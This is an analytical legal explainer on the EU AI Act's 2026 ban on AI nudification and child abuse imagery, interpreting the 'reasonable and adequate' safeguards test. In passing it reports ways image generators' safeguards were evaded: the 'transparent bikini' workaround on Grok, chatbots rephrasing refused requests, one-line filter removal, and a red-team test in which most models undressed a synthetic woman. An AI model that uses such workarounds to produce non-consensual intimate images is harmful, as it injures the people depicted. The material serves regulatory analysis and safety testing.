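# The "reasonable and adequate" safeguards standard in the EU ban on AI nudification

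## What does the EU ban on AI nudification prohibit?

Nudification is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to turn an ordinary picture of a person into a realistic nude or sexual one. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that do this without the person's consent or that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The ban covers apps built for these purposes, but it can also cover a general-purpose image generator, which makes or edits many kinds of pictures, if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against such output.

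Nudification tools take no skill to use. A user uploads a photograph of a clothed person, often copied from a social media profile, and an image model replaces the clothing with an invented naked body while keeping the face. One click is enough, according to *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page of Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament. To study how such tools affect politicians, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of that parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" and similar material. They counted 50 members, 46 of them women, as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Many of the 50 were associated with it rather than depicted, and eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The more relevant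 finding for a ban on tools is that 22 members had their names on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudifier app beside the politician's biography or portrait.

### Where the ban sits in EU law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It imposes no specific duties on most systems. Some must meet transparency rules, such as marking their output as artificial, and "high-risk" systems must meet detailed requirements. Article 5 covers the highest level of risk. It bans practices that lawmakers judged unacceptable, and documentation or human oversight cannot make them lawful. Violations of Article 5 carry the Act's heaviest fines.

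The original list had eight entries, none of which dealt with sexual images. They include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, and systems that infer the emotions of workers or pupils. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each entry.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two further prohibitions to Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers non-consensual intimate material, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM). These were an unusual addition, because much of the regulation simplifies or postpones other duties in the AI Act. Lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before an EU law's articles that guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves. They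 described non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, directed at women in particular, and argued that AI systems enable such abuse at scale.

### Non-consensual intimate material

Point (ba) concerns systems that generate or manipulate images, videos, audio "or similar material". It applies only if the material is realistic and shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's consent.

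Under recital 12, a depiction is realistic if a face, voice or body appears in a credible, real-life way, even if the setting is absurd or the result does not match what the person really looks or sounds like. A nudification tool has no information about the body under the clothes, so its output is always partly invented, but that inaccuracy is not a defence. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

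The person must also be identifiable, so point (ba) does not cover a synthetic nude of nobody in particular. It is unclear from Article 5 and the recitals whether the face must be visible, or whether a tattoo or a name in the caption would be enough. A court would probably start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, because the AI Act takes its definition of personal data from it. Under the GDPR, a person who can be identified indirectly counts as identifiable.

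Recital 12 also lists the intimate parts as the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The word "notably" introduces the list, which suggests that it is not exhaustive. Point (ba) requires a depiction of either intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so a fake video that puts someone in a sex scene can qualify even if it never shows an intimate part. An image that changes a woman's dress into a bikini usually shows neither, and so falls outside point (ba) even if she finds it humiliating.

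Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The GDPR uses the same terms, and "explicit" is the stricter standard it requires for sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life. The consent must also relate to the particular generation or manipulation. Someone who agreed to pose for a photograph, or who posted it publicly, has not thereby agreed to an altered version, and consent to one nude image does not cover another.

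A business can still offer tools for making intimate images of consenting adults. But under recital 12, if a system's purpose is to make intimate material of identifiable people, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Because that person is often not the user, a box for the user to tick would be very weak evidence of their consent.

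### What stays lawful

While the proposal was still under negotiation, the Berlin-based advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argued that any new ban should spare legitimate ways of depicting nudity. In AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) the examples were pictures in which no real person appears and pictures made with consent. The final text leaves room for both, and for a good deal more:

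- nude material that depicts no identifiable person;
- realistic but partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexually explicit activity;
- artistic nudes that do not depict an identifiable person realistically;
- virtual try-on tools and medical applications, such as anatomical simulations and mammograms, where they expose no intimate parts or the person has given consent that meets the five conditions.

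Under Recital 12, medical professionals may also, in exceptional cases, use an AI system that depicts a patient's intimate parts for diagnosis or treatment when the patient is unable to consent in an emergency. This use must stay within the limits of medical and data protection law.

The ban also excludes some edits to existing intimate pictures. Under Article 5(1b), a change does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity shown. The recital's examples are a new background, a text heading, and more contrast or brightness. A photo editor that sharpens an existing nude therefore falls outside point (ba), while one that removes the last piece of clothing from a half-dressed figure does not. The same test applies whether the starting picture is clothed, partly clothed or already explicit.

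An image that falls outside Article 5 of the AI Act can still break other laws. The European Commission made the same point about the original prohibitions. Lawmakers expressly left open criminal prosecution and national remedies that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity. The woman in the bikini picture may therefore have a claim under other laws.

### Child sexual abuse material

Point (bb) takes its definitions from Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's criminal-law directive on child sexual abuse. It covers both "material" and "performance" (live sexual exhibition of a child to an audience). Recital 11 makes clear that the ban covers wholly or partly synthetic material.

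The prohibition on child sexual abuse material is broader than the one in point (ba). It has no consent condition, since no consent could make such material lawful, and the child need not be an identifiable real person. The allowance for harmless edits in Article 5(1b) applies only to point (ba), so a provider cannot rely on it for a tool that brightens or reframes abuse images.

The ban has one exception, which applies where national law provides a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from the 2011 directive, which requires member states to punish certain conduct when someone commits it without right, and so allows for people with a legitimate reason to handle the material. Recital 13 gives two examples. Police and prosecutors may generate or manipulate such material to investigate crime or conduct proceedings. Testers may red-team an AI system (deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses)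 to check whether it complies with the ban. Because the defence depends on national law, a tester who is protected in one member state may be less clearly protected in another.

### Suppliers and users

Points (ba) and (bb) each forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. Different people carry out these acts, and the conditions of the ban differ accordingly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows the Article 3 definitions behind this division.

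A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission interprets this to include access through a website, cloud service, download or programming interface. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or starting to use one's own system in the EU.

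The ban applies to providers outside the EU if they supply the EU market. The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from Article 5, which contains the ban. Research, testing and development before release are exempt, except for testing in real-world conditions. According to recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Under Article 5(1a), a deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the forbidden material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI law, also separates the provider's conditions from the deployer's. An advertising agency that makes furniture adverts with a badly guarded image generator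 does not breach Article 5, even if the generator's provider does. The same is true if the system produces a nude by accident. The agency would break the ban if it set out to make such an image of a real person without consent, even if the generator was a lawful product or the agency had to trick its filters.

The ban on use does not appear to bind private individuals acting for personal purposes. Article 3(4) of the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) repeats the exclusion for natural persons whose activity is "purely personal". On this wording, a man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a holiday photo, for his own use, is not a deployer, so the prohibition does not bind him. Press accounts differ on whether the ban covers private individuals. Euronews (2026) reported in May, before the law's adoption, that it would affect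 users caught exploiting AI to make such content.

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that criminal activity is never purely personal, even when nobody gains money from it. If that is right, a private user who commits a crime by making the image loses the exclusion. This would bring most CSAM cases under the ban. For images of adults, it would depend on national criminal law, which may treat making an image differently from sharing it. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the Commission wrote them before the nudification ban existed. The reading also fits poorly with ordinary language, since many crimes are both personal and non-professional. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point. Until it does, the safest statement is that private users are outside the ban if their conduct is not criminal, and possibly also if it is.

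The uncertainty does not reduce providers' duties, which cover the system itself and apply even if all their customers are private individuals at home.

### When the ban took effect

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The two prohibitions, with the conditions in Article 5(1a) and (1b), have applied since 2 December 2026, so providers had just over four months to prepare.

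The ban is much better read as also covering systems launched before 2 December, although no sentence in the Omnibus states this outright. A provider might argue that it placed nothing on the market after that date, since "placing on the market" means first making a system available, and many image generators were first made available years ago. However, the Act's grace period for older high-risk systems expressly does not affect Article 5, and the European Union included no grace period for the new prohibitions, although it gave older generative systems extra time to comply with the rule on marking AI output. The 2025 guidelines also call for continuous compliance throughout a system's life, including after updates. Finally, the prohibition on use applies regardless of the software's age.

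### Two ways for a provider to break it

Under Article 5(1a), a provider who supplies a system that can produce the forbidden material violates the ban only if one of two further conditions is met.

One is intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's own instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. An app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photo has a prohibited purpose, and a disclaimer in the small print is unlikely to change that. Most of the tools on the gateway pages would presumably be caught on this ground, provided an authority can find the people behind them.

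The ban also covers systems whose providers never meant them to produce such material, if the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards against it are not "reasonable and adequate". One system not meant for this purpose is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which users used to undress women in photographs around the start of 2026. The provider of such a system has to judge how much protection is enough, and the way it advertises the system doesn't settle that.

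## When does a general-purpose image generator fall under the ban?

Weak safeguards alone do not bring a general-purpose image generator under the ban. Article 5(1a) of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the Official Journal, sets other conditions first. A provider can work through them as five questions:

1. Is the forbidden material the system's intended purpose?
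2. If not, do the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable outcome?
3. Is that outcome reproducible?
4. Can a user get it without significant technical modification?
5. If so, does the system lack reasonable and adequate safeguards?

The ban covers an app made to undress people without their consent, whatever filters it has. Any other system is lawful under points (ba) and (bb), even with no safeguards, unless the prohibited output is foreseeable, reproducible and available without significant modification.

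### Intended purpose

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines intended purpose by the provider's own statements, including the "specific context and conditions of use" it specifies. Providers therefore have a good deal of control over this part of the test, since they can keep any mention of nudity out of their materials.

A ban based on purpose alone would miss many face-swap apps that can make deepfake nudes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand and found that 109 let users make such images without the depicted person's consent, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026), which relays a report by the publication Indicator. Providers presented the apps as playful photo editors, and a typical description promised to make the user's friends laugh. Most of these providers could plausibly deny a prohibited purpose,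 so their apps would have to be judged on the other conditions.

A tool for making nudes of consenting adults is a harder case. Its stated purpose is lawful, so an authority would have to ask whether non-consensual use is foreseeable, which it plainly is, and whether the provider's consent check is good enough. Recital 12 is clumsy here because it calls for consent checks in systems "intended" to make prohibited material, although material made with valid consent is not prohibited.

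### Reasonably foreseeable

The forbidden outcome must be foreseeable because of something in the system itself. Article 5(1a) lists five features joined by "or", so one of them can be enough. Training on a large collection of nude photographs would be relevant. So would an upload button beside a text box, because together they let a user submit a real person's picture and ask for changes. A generator that draws only floor plans does not meet the condition, even if some of its users want nudes.

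The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Strictly, this definition applies to the safeguards condition, where the phrase appears, but it is also the best guide to what counts as a foreseeable outcome. A provider therefore cannot make misuse unforeseeable by forbidding it in the terms of use, since misuse is by definition use the provider did not intend. The definition also covers combinations of tools, such as a chatbot that rewrites a refused request until an image generator accepts it.

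The definition does not explain "reasonably foreseeable". The word "reasonably" suggests an objective standard based on what a competent provider would expect, whether or not the actual provider thought of it.

*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, provides good evidence of what users ask image editors to do. It describes an experiment on Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing open AI models, which also hosts small web apps, called Spaces, that run such models. AI Forensics set up an image-editing Space that logged requests but produced no images. Although nobody had advertised it for adult use, it collected more than a thousand requests in a week, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). Of all requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.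 Almost 7% of the sexual requests targeted a child.

People who look for a free editor on Hugging Face may differ from those who use their phone's photo app, so these percentages do not apply to every product. But after this experiment and the Grok affair, the provider of an editor that accepts photographs of people can hardly claim that it could not foresee such requests.

### Reproducible

The Act does not define "reproducible". In ordinary language, a result is reproducible if someone who repeats the steps gets it again. Here, "result" has to mean the kind of material, such as a realistic nude of an identifiable person, rather than the exact picture. Image generators usually start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different image each time.

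The condition excludes a one-off output that nobody can reproduce. Suppose a user asks for a beach scene with a named actress and the generator shows her with her breasts exposed, but neither the user nor anyone else can make it happen again. The provider has not broken the ban. A single screenshot is therefore weak proof of a violation if nobody can repeat the result.

It is less clear how often the result must recur. Suppose a generator produces a forbidden image once in every 1,000 attempts. A user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. The provider of a service that receives a million such requests can expect it to produce about 1,000 forbidden images, even though any single attempt will almost certainly fail.

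Article 5 does not set a rate at which safeguards must fail before the ban applies, and the recitals support more than one reading. In recital 14, the European Union defends the bans as closely tailored limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, which favours requiring more than an occasional failure. But lawmakers were also worried about abuse at scale, which favours looking at the total number of failures. A sensible middle course would be to ask whether an ordinary user who keeps trying can get the material with modest effort, but a provider cannot yet rely on that reading.

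It is also unclear whether an authority should test for reproducibility with the safeguards switched on. If they are on, nobody can reproduce the output of a well-guarded generator, so the authority never has to assess its safeguards. If they are off, the authority has to assess the safeguards of nearly every capable generator. Testing with them off fits the wording better, because Article 5(1a) treats safeguards as a separate condition, which would add little if the reproducibility test already accounted for them.

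AI Forensics also tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. It gave each of the top nine the same picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to show her topless, without trying to trick the model. Seven produced the image. AI Forensics used an AI-generated woman to limit harm, so the outputs showed no identifiable person and were not themselves forbidden under point (ba). There is little reason to think the models would have responded differently to a real photograph.

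Testing each model with one request shows how little effort is needed, but an authority would want repeated runs with several pictures to show that the result is reproducible. That seems practical, because in August 2026 AI Forensics added a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images.

### Without significant technical modification

This condition hardly matters for a generator that runs on the provider's servers. Users of a website or phone app can change their prompts, but they cannot alter the model or delete its filters, so anything they generate comes from an unmodified system. The condition matters mainly for software and models that users can download.

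The Act does define "substantial modification", but the term covers changes that affect a high-risk system's compliance or the purpose for which it was assessed. It is hard to apply to an image generator that never went through such an assessment. The extreme cases are clear enough without a definition. Rewording a prompt or choosing another setting is not a technical modification, while retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs is surely a significant one.

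The difficult cases lie between these. A downloadable generator may come with a separate filter that a user can disable by deleting one line of code. If "significant" refers to effort, the deletion is trivial, so the developer remains exposed to the ban. If it refers to the effect on the system, removing the only filter is significant. Effort is the better measure because the ban targets tools that make abuse easy. If effect were the measure, a developer could escape the ban by attaching a filter that anyone can remove in seconds.

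Ready-made add-ons are harder to classify. An add-on may take only a minute to install, but it can supply an ability that the original generator lacked. The forbidden output then results largely from someone else's work, and it is hard to say that the original system's own features made it foreseeable.

### Three examples

If a provider advertises that its app can remove clothes from any photo, the ban applies at once because the forbidden material is the app's intended purpose. If the provider renames the app an "AI art studio" and deletes the adverts, an authority may find that purpose harder to prove. It can then turn to the other conditions: the output is still foreseeable, users can still reproduce it, and they need no technical skill. The provider would have to add safeguards that block the undressing function its customers pay for.

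Suppose a provider sells a photo editor with a text prompt for holiday pictures and product shots. Its purpose is lawful, but misuse is foreseeable because users can upload a photograph of anyone and describe the change they want. If a plain request regularly produces a nude, the outcome is also reproducible, and the user has not modified the system by typing a sentence. Whether the ban applies then depends on whether the provider's safeguards are reasonable and adequate.

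An image generator that refuses plain undressing requests can still fall under the ban. The Next Web reports that Grok's users found a workaround by asking for a "transparent bikini". Once such a phrase circulates, the provider can foresee that others will use it. The Next Web also reports that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse plain undressing requests. Such products are still subject to the test if their underlying models can make the material, and whether they are lawful depends on the quality of their protections.

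If a developer removes nudity from a generator's training data, the generator may respond to a request for a nude with a smooth, doll-like figure or a body with impossible anatomy. Point (ba) does not cover such images. If they are the consistent result, the forbidden output is neither foreseeable nor reproducible, and the generator needs no further safeguards under Article 5. The developer should still test it, because some nude images may have remained in the training data and because the generator might depict a sexual scene without showing any intimate parts.

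Recital 12 lists data cleaning among the possible safeguards, so an authority could treat the absence of those images from the training data as part of the safeguards rather than as a reason why the safeguards test doesn't apply. The developer would then also have to show that it can correct reported misuse.

### Is an open-weight model a "system"?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and then run or alter. The ban covers AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. In its published answers to common questions, which predate the nudification ban, the European Commission quotes recital 97 of the Act, which states that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own, because they need further components, such as a user interface. A file of weights produces no picture until other software loads it and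 passes it a prompt.

Publishing the weights alone probably does not breach Article 5, because points (ba) and (bb) mention only systems, whereas the Act's definition of placing on the market mentions both systems and general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers had both terms available when they wrote the ban. The Commission says that an open-source release can count as placing a model on the market, even if it is free, but this triggers the Act's separate duties for models.

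Those duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, plus risk management for models that pose a systemic risk, but none of them specifically forbids a model that can make intimate images. *Recital 104*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also exempts open-source models without systemic risk from transparency-related requirements. A small company that builds an editor on such a model may therefore receive little information from the model's developer and still be fully responsible for the finished system.

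Many releases contain more than weights. A developer who adds a working web demo has supplied an interface and therefore probably a system. A download that includes a command-line script for running the model is a less clear case. Recital 97 gives a user interface only as an example of the components a model needs to become a system, so a script might be enough.

### Fine-tunes, add-ons and products built on open models

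Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It often produces a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes how the base model behaves. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, cites earlier research that found sexually explicit model variants on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. Such variants can depict a particular person after training on as few as 20 photographs.

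Two rules in the AI Act and related guidance deal with people who modify someone else's AI, but neither determines who is the provider under the nudification ban. One is the Commission's guidance on models, which treats a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change is significant. It suggests a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original, and training on 20 photographs would use far less. But this threshold determines who has the duties for models and doesn't determine who supplies a system.

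The other rule, Article 25, covers high-risk systems. As CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* explains, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Under the amended article, the original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system. Lawmakers wrote no matching rule for systems banned under Article 5.

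The Act's general definition of a provider applies here. The Act also recognises a "downstream provider", who builds a system around a model, whether their own or somebody else's. A person who takes an open model, adds an undressing fine-tune and offers the result through a commercial website is therefore the provider of a new system. Its purpose is prohibited, and the amount of training makes no difference.

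It is less clear that the ban covers an add-on, such as a LoRA, published by itself. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish internet-freedom site, Alexandersson (2026) considers it unclear whether the ban covers distributing weights in the same way as a finished system. But the article also says that anyone who makes a LoRA for undressing people is the provider of a prohibited system and may not share it in the EU. These positions are hard to reconcile. A LoRA's purpose may be obvious, but Article 5 requires a system, and a LoRA is even less of a complete system than the base model, since it does nothing until a user combines it with that model and with software to run both.

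A hobbyist who gives away an undressing tool and earns nothing from it may also fall outside the ban, because only commercial supply places a system on the market. Supplying the tool directly to private users would not usually count as putting it into service either, since private users are generally not deployers. Advertising or paid membership would make commercial activity much easier to show.

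The Next Web argues that the EU ban targets apps while the capability lies upstream, in models on Hugging Face. This criticism is fair for bare weights but less convincing for Spaces, which combine a model with an interface and so look like systems in their own right. AI Forensics found signs of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. The creators of the rest could well be in breach if they act commercially and have no other effective protection.

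Hugging Face itself did not develop these Spaces, and its policy prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery. According to The Next Web, defenders of open source say that a repository is not a nudification service and that blaming it would mean blaming any cloud host too. The Act's definitions give them some support, because a company that passes on someone else's system is at most a "distributor", and placing a system on the market covers only its first supply. Alexandersson notes that platforms may still have to act under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services and illegal content.

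### Open source and the release strategy

Under Article 2(12), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act's open-source exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. An open-source developer must therefore check that the Article 5 ban does not apply before relying on the exemption. With a full exemption, the maker of an undressing app could escape the ban by publishing its code under an open licence, even though the fake nudes would be just as harmful.

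Under Recital 12, when someone gets around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given the "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A company that runs its generator on a website can watch for misuse and change the filter for everyone. A developer who has released a system for download cannot change the copies on other people's computers, but could still correct the official version and warn those who build on it.

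The recital mentions the release strategy only in connection with correction. For prevention, it says more generally that measures should be reasonable for the specific system. An open-source developer might argue that this allows lighter protection before release too. But it is at least as plausible that a developer who cannot repair a system later should take more care before publishing it.

In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) feared that a ban could go further than intended and endanger open-source development. They argued that making developers liable for every conceivable use would be unworkable, because no developer can guarantee that its safeguards will never be circumvented. They wanted responsibility to fall on whoever removes the safeguards, and asked lawmakers to consider extra measures for open-source providers who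 take reasonable precautions.

The final text addresses much of this concern. On the most natural reading, it leaves bare models outside the ban. It also does not hold a developer responsible for output that requires significant technical modification. However, it contains no safe harbour for open-source projects and no express rule that moves liability to the person who removes the safeguards. A developer who releases a complete generator with a filter that any user can switch off is therefore still at risk under Article 5, even if someone else switches it off. The risk is small if only retraining can remove the safeguards.

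## Are "reasonable" and "adequate" defined?

The articles of the AI Act do not define "reasonable" or "adequate". Dan Frieth criticised this on 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply, on Reclaim The Net, a website that campaigns for free speech and online privacy. He argued that the articles also name no product and set no pass mark, so providers cannot know whether they comply. A provider that guesses wrong risks the heaviest fines in the Act. In the European Commission's press release of the same day, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen promised to hold providers to account if they "are not doing enough", but did not say how much would be enough.

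Frieth is right that the Act's articles don't define "reasonable" or "adequate". Lawmakers amended Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions, in the same regulation that created the ban. They rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies, but did not define the two words that can decide whether an image generator is legal. The omission is awkward because, in recital 11, the European Union gave clarity for providers as one of its reasons for the ban. In May, Euronews also quoted the Irish MEP Michael McNamara on "a big lack of legal certainty until now".

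Frieth also quotes a critique by Seck and Maier (2026) in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. Their critique is weaker support because it addressed proposals and appeared on 31 March, more than three months before the law was adopted. Recital 12 of the final text explains both words.

### What recital 12 explains

Under recital 12, preventive measures should be "reasonable for the specific AI system". They count as adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and "demonstrably prevent or ..." the likelihood of forbidden output.

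The word "demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence that its safeguards work. A strict policy or a large safety budget would not be enough if nobody had measured whether the filter works. The provider must also account for users who try to get around the safeguards by reasonably foreseeable methods that take no significant technical modification. A filter that blocks the word "naked" but allows a well-known euphemism would probably fail the standard.

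A provider has to meet both conditions for adequacy. If a company attaches the best filter on the market to a model the filter was not designed for, and half of all undressing requests still succeed, its measures may be state of the art but are not adequate.

Conversely, a company might block every forbidden image with a crude old method, such as rejecting all photographs that contain people. Read literally, recital 12 would not count this method as adequate if better techniques exist. But an authority seems unlikely to fine a provider whose system produces nothing forbidden. Article 5 gives it little basis for doing so, because the safeguards are meant to prevent forbidden output.

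The standard also rises over time. "State of the art" refers to the level a field has reached, so a filter that was adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate two years later, even if neither the law nor the filter has changed.

"Reasonable" gets much less explanation. Under recital 12, a provider should consider the specific system, but explaining "reasonable" as "reasonable for the specific AI system" is close to circular. The recital doesn't mention the size of the company, the price of a filter or the number of harmless pictures the filter would block, all of which could matter.

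The two words can also conflict. Imagine a two-person company whose photo editor would be safe only with a filter that costs more than the company earns. No measure is both reasonable for this company and adequate. Article 5(1a) bans a system that "does not have reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and on a literal reading this editor has none. The company could reply with recital 14, where lawmakers defend the ban as proportionate partly because it requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures. The literal reading is better, because otherwise a company could lawfully sell a dangerous tool if it had too little money to make it safe. A company that cannot afford the filter can remove the function that accepts photographs of people.

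### What it leaves open

Recital 12 sets no maximum failure rate. It uses "sufficiently" to explain "adequate", which leaves open how much reduction is enough. Providers must achieve that reduction "in each specific case", which probably means authorities should assess each system on its own facts. If the phrase meant each individual request, the standard would come close to zero tolerance.

Lawmakers also did not name a benchmark, a fixed set of test requests for comparing systems. Without one, two providers can both report blocking 99% of forbidden requests, even if one tested only plain requests and the other tested every known way to get around its safeguards.

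Lawmakers also did not appoint anyone to declare what the state of the art is. It could mean what the best company does, what most competent companies do, or what researchers have published. The difference matters to small providers because Google and OpenAI may have excellent filters that smaller competitors have never seen and so cannot copy.

Providers of high-risk AI systems will be able to follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that providers who follow these standards comply with the requirements the standards cover. The nudification ban has no such arrangement. Lawmakers postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because standards and guidance were late, yet they let the nudification ban start after four months without a standard.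 The urgency of the abuse may justify that choice, but the lack of a standard makes Frieth's complaint stronger than the missing definitions alone would.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may fill some of these gaps. They will not settle the matter, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges for its 2025 guidelines.

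### How much weight a recital carries

The explanation of "adequate" would be more useful to providers if it were in an article rather than a recital. In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998, case C-162/97), a classic authority on this point, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a preamble, the part of a law that contains the recitals, "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the law's provisions.

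Recitals still matter a great deal in practice. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, notes that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. A recital can therefore help explain an unclear word in an article, but it cannot overrule clear wording. No article explains "adequate", so a court would almost certainly look to recital 12 for its meaning. But a provider could not rely on the recital if it required less than Article 5 does.

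### "Reliably prevent" or "sufficiently reduce"?

Recital 12 may set a lower standard than Article 5(1a). The article calls for safeguards "to reliably prevent" forbidden output, while the recital also accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose a photo editor without protection carries out 90 of every 100 undressing requests, and a filter cuts that number to 15. The filter eliminates more than four-fifths of the forbidden images, which might count as a sufficient reduction. But the editor still carries out roughly one in seven undressing requests, so the filter does not reliably prevent the forbidden output.

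If the two texts conflict, the article prevails under *Nilsson*, so the provider in this example cannot avoid the ban by citing its large reduction.

The two can be read together, though. "Reliably" does not mean "always", since people call a car reliable even if it occasionally breaks down. Recital 12 itself uses the words "to reliably prevent" shortly before the passage on sufficient reduction, so lawmakers evidently thought the two were compatible. The most sensible reading is that a reduction is sufficient when the remaining failures are rare enough for prevention to be reliable. On this reading, only the remaining failures count, regardless of how bad the provider's system used to be.

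Article 5(1a) fits badly with the strictest reading, under which a single forbidden image proves a violation. The same sentence requires safeguards that "correct observed or reported misuse". If prevention had to be perfect, a lawful system would never have any misuse to correct.

A court might call a safeguard reliable if it fails once in 100 requests, but probably not if the court considers users who keep trying rather than single requests. Neither Article 5 nor recital 12 indicates which approach is right.

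### Is open wording unlawful?

Open wording is common in EU law, and the Digital Omnibus has other examples. It requires "state-of-the-art security" for sensitive data that companies use to detect bias, and requires suppliers to help the makers of high-risk systems based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The amending text does not define either phrase.

Lawmakers have good reasons to write this way. A law that named a particular filter would soon be out of date and would give its maker a captive market. A numerical pass mark would need an official test, and developers could tune their systems to pass it without making them safer against other requests.

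Even so, the EU law principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their duties and foresee the consequences of their actions. Courts apply it more strictly to rules that carry penalties.

In case C-143/93, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customs regulation no longer applied from 1 January 1988 because of the principle of legal certainty. The regulation relied on an older system for classifying goods, and nobody had amended it when a new system took over on that date. That is a more basic defect than an open-ended word, so the case does little to show that "reasonable and adequate" is too vague.

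Providers have a better argument based on the severity of the penalties. In recital 15, lawmakers accept that penalties for breaching the ban may be criminal in nature. If they are, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects providers from being convicted of something that was not an offence when they did it. A provider could argue that this rules out punishment under a standard that an authority worked out only afterwards.

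That argument would not help a provider whose photo editor has no safeguards and undresses anyone on a plain request, because such a provider cannot seriously claim that the word "adequate" was confusing. The uncertainty affects providers who have made a real effort and still have occasional failures. To protect them, a court would probably read the doubtful words narrowly or reduce a fine before it would declare the whole test invalid.

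### The comparison with data security

European courts already apply a similar test in data protection law. Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations that handle personal data to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep it secure, but does not say exactly which measures are appropriate. According to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a law journal note, the first judgment specifically about these requirements came in case C-340/21.

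That judgment is *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In July 2019, the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's computer system and that personal data from it was on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, identified as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. The agency answered that it had taken all necessary precautions and was not liable for an attack by outsiders. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether a successful attack is enough to show that the security measures were not appropriate.

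The Court of Justice answered that it is not. It reasoned that the GDPR's system is meant to manage risk rather than eliminate it. It added that organisations' duty to be able to show that their measures are appropriate would make no sense if the law required them to prevent every breach. This argument closely resembles the one about the duty to correct misuse under Article 5(1a).

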